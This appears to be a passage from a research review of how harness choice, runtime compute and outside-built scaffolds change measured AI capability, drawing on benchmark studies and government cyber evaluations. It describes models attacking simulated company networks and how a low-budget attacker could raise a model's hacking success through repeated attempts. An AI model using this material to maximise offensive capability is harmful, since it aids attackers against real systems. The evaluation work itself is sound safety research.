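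The largest difference in success, 8 points, is four tasks, and each model attempted each task only once per harness. A second table in the paper gives slightly different counts, which would make the largest difference 10 points. Vats and Golev also gave the three harnesses nearly identical standing instructions, which normally differ between harnesses.

*Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that, with the model held fixed, the choice of harness changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of 9 to 18. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) kept the model and harness fixed but limited the agent to one tool, which runs code. Success rates were statistically tied in every combination, but costs changed.

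Cost still matters for the elicitation gap, because an actor whose harness uses a fortieth of the tokens can make many more attempts on the same budget.

A score can also change when the setup stays the same, because a model's answers vary. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and then repeating the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses altered about as many task results as repeating a run did. Where the data could put an upper limit on the difference in score between harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. An evaluator can therefore happen to choose a harness that lowers a particular model's score, even if harnesses make little difference on average.

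### Native and generic harnesses across 13 models

In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) reanalysed a comparison by Ramp, a business software company. Ramp had run each model in its native harness, which the model's developer supplies, and in a generic harness that offered only a command line. The table shows the three models that lost the most performance in the generic harness and the three that lost the least. The strength index combines several tests into one score.

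| Model | Strength index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across 13 models, stronger ones tended to lose less. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. Strength accounted for only about 30% of the variation in losses. Muse Wonder and Terra have almost the same index, but Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and Terra lost 9.8.

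The two Anthropic models in the table did about as well or better in the generic harness, while the two OpenAI models each lost almost 10 points. Differences in how the companies train their models could therefore produce much the same pattern as differences in strength. Either way, an evaluator using only the generic harness would have underestimated Terra and Luna, and one using only the native harness would have slightly underestimated Opus 5.5.

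### The 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports larger effects. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of these questions, three times each, to Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (from weakest to strongest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Each model ran in three harnesses. ReAct was again the plain loop. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model made a plan, carried it out and checked the answer in separate roles. In the planner-executor harness, the model wrote a plan and then started afresh with that plan as its instructions. On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness.

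That figure leaves out runs in which a software fault occurred. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own programming library didn't recognise, and this spoiled 314 runs, all in the two planning harnesses. If these runs count as failures, Opus scores 70% instead of 84%, and the gap halves to 14 points. Counting them as failures penalises a harness for a fault elsewhere, but leaving them out could inflate the score if the fault occurred mostly on hard questions.

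The harnesses also had different tools. The planning harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser and no editor. A comparison with ReAct therefore tests the tools as well as the structure. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and Opus's scores on the harder questions differed between them by only 4 points with all runs included and 1 point with the faulty runs excluded. The difference was 11 points for Gemini and 20 to 26 for Haiku.

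Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, with the faulty runs removed, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank as models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, which shows no such trend. But these gaps include the comparison with ReAct, which had different tools. When the tools were equal, Haiku was far more sensitive to the harness than the other four models at both levels of difficulty, so the experiment is weak evidence against the prediction.

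To limit costs, Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers. A planning harness provides some of the same help, so it may have helped more here than it would have with reasoning mode on.

### How weak was the worst harness?

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the largest spread in scores. It tested models on 350 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One experiment ran the model GLM 5.1 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, which was connected to the test in two different ways. GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the problems with the simpler connection and 71.2% with the fuller one.

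The simpler connection required the model to write its changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines to alter in a strict format. A wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. With the fuller connection, the model edited the files directly and the testing program produced the patch, which reduced the failure rate to below 1.5%.

The 52-point difference is therefore weak evidence of how well GLM 5.1 can program. Error messages in the failed runs would also show what had gone wrong, so an evaluator who read even a few would be unlikely to report 19.3% as the limit of the model's ability.

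Zheng and colleagues then ran three models in seven working harnesses, three times each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 for GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent was the worst harness for all three models. It was also the cheapest. The Qwen runs cost $39 in GenericAgent and $104 in Hermes Agent, the best performer. Without GenericAgent and a variant derived from it, the gaps shrink to 10.3 points for Qwen, 4.4 for GLM and 5.6 for DeepSeek.

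Many of the tasks were also flawed because the project's stored history still contained the official fix, which a model could look up. When the researchers removed that history, Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8 points, about as much as many harness changes shift a score. They made this correction before the main comparison.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and repairing software. For nine of the ten models tested, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best harness than in the worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode.

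The researchers traced part of this collapse to a missing tool. Goose had no separate tool for reading text files, because a model could do that through the command line, but Qwen kept trying to call one. In 261 runs that the researchers inspected, it requested unavailable tools 69 times, almost always to read a file. It made no such mistake in OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool, and the other models switched to the command line in Goose. Even when Qwen got the information it needed, it sometimes kept reconsidering details and never wrote the required plan.

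Qwen also scored only 34.3 in Nanobot. In the other five harnesses it scored between 58.3 and 65.1, a range of 6.8 points, similar to that of the other models. Yao and colleagues ran each task only once in each harness, so some of these smaller differences may be due to chance. They cannot all be due to chance, because six of the ten models scored lowest in Nanobot.

The average scores include partial credit. GLM-5.3 fully completed 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, although its average scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points. Complete success is the better measure for many dangerous activities, because an attack that is three-quarters finished may achieve nothing.

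### Why the results differ

The largest gaps arose because the baselines were poor. GLM 5.1 scored 19.3% because it had to write patches by hand, and Qwen3.8-27B failed in Goose partly because it didn't adapt to the tools on offer. GPT-4 Turbo, which improved sharply in the Naptime project, also started with a setup that lacked suitable tools. METR, by contrast, compared harnesses that were all known to work.

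Training affects how well a model performs in an unfamiliar harness. The base version of GPT-4 did very badly in a plain harness, and further training fixed most of that. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment in which additional training raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's harness, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The gain in Qwen Code was likely small because the model had already learned to use that harness.

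As in Ramp's data, models with higher average scores in *Harness-Bench* varied less between harnesses (the correlation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). But the strongest models still varied in how often they fully completed a task. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate ranged from 23% to 32%.

A model sometimes does better in another harness than in its developer's own, particularly outside programming. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), a test of professional patent work, GPT-5.6 Sol did best in Anthropic's Claude Code, while Anthropic's Opus did best in Hermes. Six models averaged 30.3 in Claude Code and between 24.1 and 25.4 in three other harnesses. In *DAR* (2026), which tests legal and rule-based reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored much higher in Terminus-KIRA, a third-party harness, than in OpenAI's Codex.

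Most of the experiments that found small differences used ordinary programming tasks, which companies train their models and design their harnesses for. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often cover less familiar work. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and handling security flaws, found that OpenHands cost substantially more and succeeded less often than other harnesses. OpenHands loaded whole files into the prompt and used up the model's context window, while the others searched for the relevant lines. This is some evidence that the harness matters in cybersecurity, although a competent tester could avoid this problem by trying a second harness.

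Small samples add uncertainty. If two harnesses give different results on a share q of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most √(q/n). In Arjmandi's GPT-5.5 runs, the harnesses gave different results on about one task in eight. At that rate, an experiment with 50 tasks has a standard error of up to 5 points and a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,200 tasks.

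Few tests are that large. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, has 500. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the top eight entries on the benchmark's public ranking were within 14 solved tasks of each other. It also compared 29 pairs of entries near the top and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. A small experiment can therefore show "no significant difference" even if the true gain is 5 or even 10 points.

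The room left for improvement also limits the gain an experiment can find. GPT-5.5 solved all 19 of Arjmandi's contest problems in both harnesses, so those problems could not have shown a difference. On Starace's harder questions, GPT-5.5 scored 76% in ReAct and could have gained at most 24 points, while Opus started at 56% and had room to gain 28. A few points can still matter a great deal near the top of the scale, since a rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures.

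### Why best minus worst is the wrong measure

The gap between the best and worst harness in a comparison shows how much performance an evaluator could lose by choosing the worst one. It equals the elicitation gap only if the evaluator used the worst harness and the comparison included the best one anyone could obtain.

The next table replaces the worst harness with the median one, the fourth best of seven. The median better represents what an evaluator would use if they picked a reasonable harness without trying to find the best.

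| Model | Experiment | Best minus worst, in points | Best minus median, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yao and colleagues | 39.2 | 3.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | Yao and colleagues | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yao and colleagues | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | Zheng and colleagues | 24.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Zheng and colleagues | 10.2 | 5.2 |

An evaluator who tried several harnesses and reported the highest score would miss less still.

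Chance also inflates the gap between the best and worst harness scores. If seven harnesses are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 5.4 points on average. This false gap grows as researchers test more harnesses.

In Starace's results for GPT-5.5, the best of three harnesses beat the worst by 5.8 points on the harder questions, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 13.2. That interval was almost bound to lie above zero even if the harnesses were equally good, because the highest of three scores can never be below the lowest. When Starace compared the same two harnesses directly, the interval ran from −1.6 to +13.2, which includes zero.

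A better test is to choose a harness on one set of tasks and measure the benefit on another. Yao and colleagues did this by picking the best harness for each model and comparing these choices with a single harness for all models. Much of the apparent advantage of matching harnesses to models disappeared on new tasks. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points, though the share of fully completed tasks rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

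These comparisons can also understate the elicitation gap, because most of them cover only harnesses that anyone can download, while an attacker might spend months building one for a single purpose. In a small test of further development, Zheng and colleagues used a program called Meta-Harness to automatically rewrite GenericAgent to raise its scores. Scores rose by 2.8 to 6.6 points, although the rewriting process had used the same tasks. With all three models, the rewritten version still scored lower than Hermes Agent, which was already available.

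To estimate what a competent evaluator misses, a skilled team would have to start from the evaluator's own harness, improve it on practice tasks and then measure the gain on tasks it had never used. METR's 2024 experiment comes closest. Its team started with a working harness, made a serious effort to improve it and kept the 195 test tasks out of development. The score rose by 8 points, with a wide margin of error, but the model has long since been replaced.

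## Experiments that give the same model more computing at run time

Researchers can also keep the harness the same and let the model use more tokens. The gains range from almost nothing to a several-fold increase in the length of task a model can complete, depending on the kind of task and the initial token budget.

### Longer runs, more attempts and more agents

A fixed model can use more computing at run time in three main ways. It can work longer on one attempt, by reasoning at greater length or taking more steps with its tools. It can make many separate attempts at the same task. Or several copies can work together and share what they find.

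A longer attempt helps only if the model can notice a mistake and recover from it. The harness also has to keep the text within the model's input limit, often by replacing older text with a summary. Separate attempts have to differ to be useful, and a team of agents needs a task it can divide and a way to decide which findings to pass on.

Above all, someone or something has to recognise a correct answer. A programmer can find the one working program among 100 by running them all, so the 99 failures cost only money. But 100 different diagnoses don't help a patient unless a doctor can tell which one is right.

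How much a model gains from longer reasoning also depends on its training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training on hard problems under a fixed token limit improved a model's answers within that limit but made it worse at using additional tokens. When both models were given the same larger budget, the trained model could do worse than the original.

### The chance of at least one success

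Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A tester who made only five attempts would see no success about 90% of the time.

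Extra attempts help much less if some tasks are impossible for the model. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test with one attempt per task. If it has a 2% chance of solving each task on each attempt, 100 attempts per task will solve about 87% of them. But the model would also score 2% if it had no chance on nine-tenths of the tasks and a 20% chance on the rest. In that case, 100 attempts per task would solve 10% of the tasks, and a million attempts wouldn't solve any more.

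Attempts can also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unclear instruction misleads the model on every attempt, and otherwise each attempt has a 4% chance of success. A single attempt then has a 2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only 49%. If the model instead has ten different approaches, each with a 2% chance of success, and repeats each one ten times with the same result, its 100 attempts count as ten and the chance falls to 18%.

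As in these examples, any variation in p around the same average lowers the result, because each extra point of p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)^k than the one before. Putting a test's average score into the formula therefore gives the highest score that repeated attempts could achieve, unless later attempts learn from earlier ones.

Researchers often report a measure called pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. From n recorded attempts, of which c were correct, they calculate

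pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one of 12 attempts succeeded, pass@1 is 8% and pass@10 is 83%. If none succeeded, the estimate is zero for every k, although a true p as high as 22% would be compatible with 12 failures at the usual 95% confidence level.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solved could keep rising as the number of attempts grew over several orders of magnitude. A mix of easy and hard problems can produce this gradual rise, because each increase in the number of attempts lets the model solve another group of harder problems.

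### Where the curves flatten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the broadest set of experiments. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five tests in one simple harness. They ran each task five times both with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the computing budget above the top of its usual range.

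| Test | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Curve at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | Rising for all six models |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Rising for most newer models |
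| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | Flat for most models |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | Flat for all six models |

The fourth column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased, so that the rows are easier to compare. McFadyen and colleagues describe both software tests as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. But scores on TerminalBench rose 1.3 points with only 37% more tokens, a rate close to that of FrontierMath. That rate was measured over a small increase in budget and may not hold for larger ones. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the sample had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

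A "rising" curve may be rising very slowly. The researchers counted a curve as flat if it was gaining less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so a gain of about 0.3 points from the last doubling was enough for a curve to count as rising.

The gain from extra tokens also depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro look small in the table because its usual budget was already past the range where extra tokens help most. METR's fourfold increase in Claude Code's budget, to 32 million tokens, was also in a range where extra tokens make little difference.

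Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting the model answer repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points without it. Even without feedback, the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most tests, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who can't recognise a right answer can therefore expect lower performance than the table shows.

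Extra attempts should help someone attacking a computer system more than a novice following a model's instructions for making a pathogen, because the attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and the novice has no such quick check.

Models also repeated themselves, even when invited to try something substantially different. The harness ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 92% to 100% of unsolved runs ended this way, with much of the budget unused. Some of the curves may therefore be flat because the models' attempts lacked variety, which another harness might overcome.

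McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, again counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded. The short runs solved 61% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, while the long run solved 42%. On the software and mathematics tests, the short runs' advantage was only 3 to 6 points. Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs.

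### The institute's cybersecurity tests

Some of the steadiest gains came on cybersecurity tasks. AISI and Irregular, a company that runs its own security evaluations, tested models at much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about $10.

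Older models gained less from the larger budgets, but McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on these narrow tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI found that in cybersecurity and software, an agent needs thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour, and billions for tasks that take a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete tasks that take a person about 40 minutes with 80% reliability. With 50 million, it could complete tasks of about four hours at the same reliability.

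AISI estimates that the same increase raised the figure for the leading models from about two hours to 14. This estimate is less secure because, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. AISI keeps using the 2.5-million limit so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt with the limit, and all six without it.

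AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over from the inside. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the range in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps and was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

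A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, but that gain came from different weights rather than more runtime compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average progress levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high number of steps but short of completion.

Weaker models levelled off much earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

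A better model can matter more than extra attempts with an old one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reported that both models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and a setup error gave it a head start.

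The Last Ones also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder who makes many attempts may be noticed, so scores on such a range probably overstate how much extra computing helps against a well-defended company.

### Attackers with a fixed budget

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) based the computing budget on what an attacker could afford. They gave a simulated attacker eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on 36 tasks from a contest for high-school students. It could use only what the model learned from its own attempts, not outside advice or a stronger model.

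The model scored 58% with one attempt per task. The best use of the budget raised its score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Part of this gain comes from repetition, because the model was allowed several attempts for the higher score.

Having the model rewrite the task instructions after each failure worked best. It did better than retrying with the same instructions, probably because new instructions made the next attempt less likely to fail for the same reason. Allowing more steps per attempt also helped, but the model often got stuck repeating the same command.

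Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs. This produced a different model, but the results illustrate the trade-off in the formula. After ten passes through the training data, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers had become more alike and it did worse when it had many attempts.

Repetition also requires a task that the attacker can restart from the same point. This is possible for someone studying a program on their own computer, but not for someone facing a login page that locks an account after several failures. In the second case, k may be 1 however large the budget is. Wei and colleagues found that a small budget improved results much less in these one-chance settings.

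The tasks were easy and the model is now old, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current models. But the experiment shows that an attacker can get better results from a model than a one-attempt test measures, without spending much money.

Extra spending helps with some security work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used records of completed runs to calculate what each agent would have achieved with less money. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with both the money and the tokens available. On BOTS v1, which tests the investigation of attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a comparatively low cost, and more expensive runs were not necessarily better. Agents often spent money on more searches after they had missed the crucial piece of information.

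### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known uses of runtime compute far exceed the budgets in these tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described how a group of roughly 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone.

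That is at least 1,300 times AISI's limit of 100 million tokens for a run on a cyber range. The true ratio is larger, because AISI's limit also includes text the model reads, and a harness resends much of the same text at every step. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that including this repeated text shifts a curve along a logarithmic budget scale but doesn't change its shape.

The average agent wrote about 13 million tokens, so most of the scale came from the number of agents rather than from unusually long runs. OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, and later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Nearly 100 agents had also solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in around 50 hours, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

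A computer can check a proof, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the result into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. For a task without such a check, 10,000 agents could produce a huge number of plausible answers that people would have to sort through.

This was not a controlled experiment on a fixed model, because OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version during the work and its staff moved agents between problems. The company also didn't report what 1,000 agents, or one agent, would have achieved on Navier–Stokes. The result shows what a very capable model can accomplish with a very large budget, but not how much each increase in the budget contributed.

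There is much less controlled evidence on teams of agents. In preliminary tests by METR, using several copies of a model didn't always improve results. GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which uses several copies of the model at each step, than in the simple ReAct loop, but Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct.

### What falling prices change

The developer and blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents generated across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes problem. Few attackers could pay this much today, but prices can fall while the model stays the same.

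If one attempt costs c, a budget of b buys b/c attempts. Suppose each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success. At $10 per attempt, $100 buys ten attempts and an 18% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $1, the same $100 buys 100 attempts and the chance rises to 87%. A(b, t) in the definition of the elicitation gap has then grown, although b has not. An evaluator choosing a safety margin therefore has to consider future prices as well as the attacker's budget.

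The pattern in AISI's narrow cyber tasks implies a similar result for longer runs. If each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of points, then someone with a fixed budget gains about that many points each time the price per token halves. This can continue only while scores still rise with more tokens.

Models already differ widely in price. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures show that an attacker may be able to switch to a cheaper model, but not how quickly the price of any one model falls.

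A cheaper model can sometimes make up for lower ability by using more tokens. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The cost of a success depends on the price per token and on how many attempts fail. Irregular divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. When attempts have too few tokens, almost none succeed, and the cost per success is very high. It falls as the token budget per attempt grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway.

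New models don't always succeed at a lower cost. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

The wait could also be long for very expensive setups. A setup that costs R times an actor's budget becomes affordable after its price has halved log₂(R) times. One that costs ten times the budget needs only three or four halvings, but a price of $6.5 million would have to halve between nine and ten times to reach $10,000. If the price halved every year, a rate assumed here for illustration, that would take more than nine years, and a better model would probably make the old setup unnecessary long before then.

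Lower token prices also don't help a model that has stopped making progress. If GLM-5.2 can't get past step 11 however many tokens it uses, cheaper tokens only make its failed attempts less expensive.

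## What outside builders got from models after release

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can run it in harnesses the developer never tested. The best-documented cases come from puzzle games and scientific software tasks between November 2025 and September 2026. In three of them, a fixed model's score rose by more than 20 percentage points within about three weeks of release. Some headline gains are larger than the real ones because the later score came from easier tasks or corrected marking.

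### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Several of these cases use ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning the foundation hides them from the public but sends them to AI companies' services to test their models. The last 55 are fully private and used only for a contest.

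For each level a model completes, it scores (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A model that scores 30% could therefore have finished all of the games, not just 30% of them, with about 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline.

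The foundation wants to measure the model rather than the harness builder's ingenuity, so its official harness gives the model a short prompt and no tools. At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a harness that discarded the model's reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI looked for the cause and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that, after every action, the official harness discarded the private reasoning behind it. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

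OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises old text instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

Outside builders had already got much higher scores from the same model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 85.1% on 9 July 2026 for NOOA, a harness from NVIDIA researchers, and 99.0% on 15 July for a harness by Sergey Rodionov. OpenAI published its explanation two weeks later. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version of Rodionov's harness. The model writes a program that imitates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan the next moves.

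In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) show where such gains can come from. They started from the official harness and added one feature at a time until they had their own, also called VISTA.

| Change, added to those above it | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each picture written out as numbers | 13.3% |
| Real images instead of numbers | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
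| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files for the model's notes | 70.1% |
| A store of all past images, which the model can search and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for any part of an image | 99.0% |

The gain at each step depends on the order in which Han and colleagues added the features. Adding images at the start raised the score by 34 points, but replacing them with numbers in the finished harness left the score about the same. A model that can't remember its earlier reasoning may benefit more from a clear image than one that can. Raising the limits on actions and time changed the rules of the test rather than the harness, but it added only about 4 points.

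### Claude Opus 5: a perfect score within five days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a record at the time. ARC Prize had little time for testing, so it ran the model only at "high" reasoning effort, although the model had higher settings.

Five days after the release, the community leaderboard listed a score of 100% for Opus 5 in a harness called Tycho. Later, NVIDIA reported 100% with its harness AVO, Han and colleagues reported 100% with VISTA, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.95% with an open-source harness meant for general use.

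The commonly cited rise from 30% to 100% compares scores on two different sets of games. The 30.2% came from the semi-private games, while all four teams used the public ones. Han and colleagues calculated from the official results that Opus 5 had scored 40.7% on the public games, so the gain on the same games was about 59 points. Part of that gain came from higher reasoning effort, since Tycho and VISTA both ran the model at a higher setting than ARC Prize had. NVIDIA warned readers not to treat the difference between 30% and 100% as a measure of AVO's contribution.

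ARC Prize has published conflicting statements about which games are harder. Its 2026 report described the public games as materially easier, while its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. The official results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 fit the report better, because the two models scored about 5 and 10 points higher on the public games.

The successful harnesses had quite different designs. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a harness in which the model playing the game could ask a second agent to write and test a program that imitated the game. VISTA used images and notes but no such program. AVO gave the model only numbers, kept a lasting memory of what it had learned, and added a supervisor that stepped in when the model stopped making progress.

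In all of them, the model kept a usable record of what it had done. An experiment by Lehmann and colleagues with the older Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that the record mattered more than the programs. With Tycho's record-keeping but no program imitating the game, Opus 4.8 scored 79.1%. The best way of using a program raised this to 88.5%. They ran each version only once, so the 9-point difference is less certain than the high starting point.

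Builders could have tuned their harnesses to the public games, which anyone can play and study. Lehmann and colleagues used five of the 25 games for development, but Opus 5 also got full marks on the other 20. They chose between versions of Tycho using results from all 25 games, which could have made the chosen version look slightly better than it was.

Some of the harnesses also appear to work on other tasks. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs for its graphics chips, and changed only the tools and the scoring for ARC-AGI-3, although it took several ideas for the new tools from VISTA. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better with VISTA than with minimal harnesses on 44 browser games and 39 visual puzzles from other benchmarks. None of these teams reported a result on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, so the perfect scores alone can't rule out tuning.

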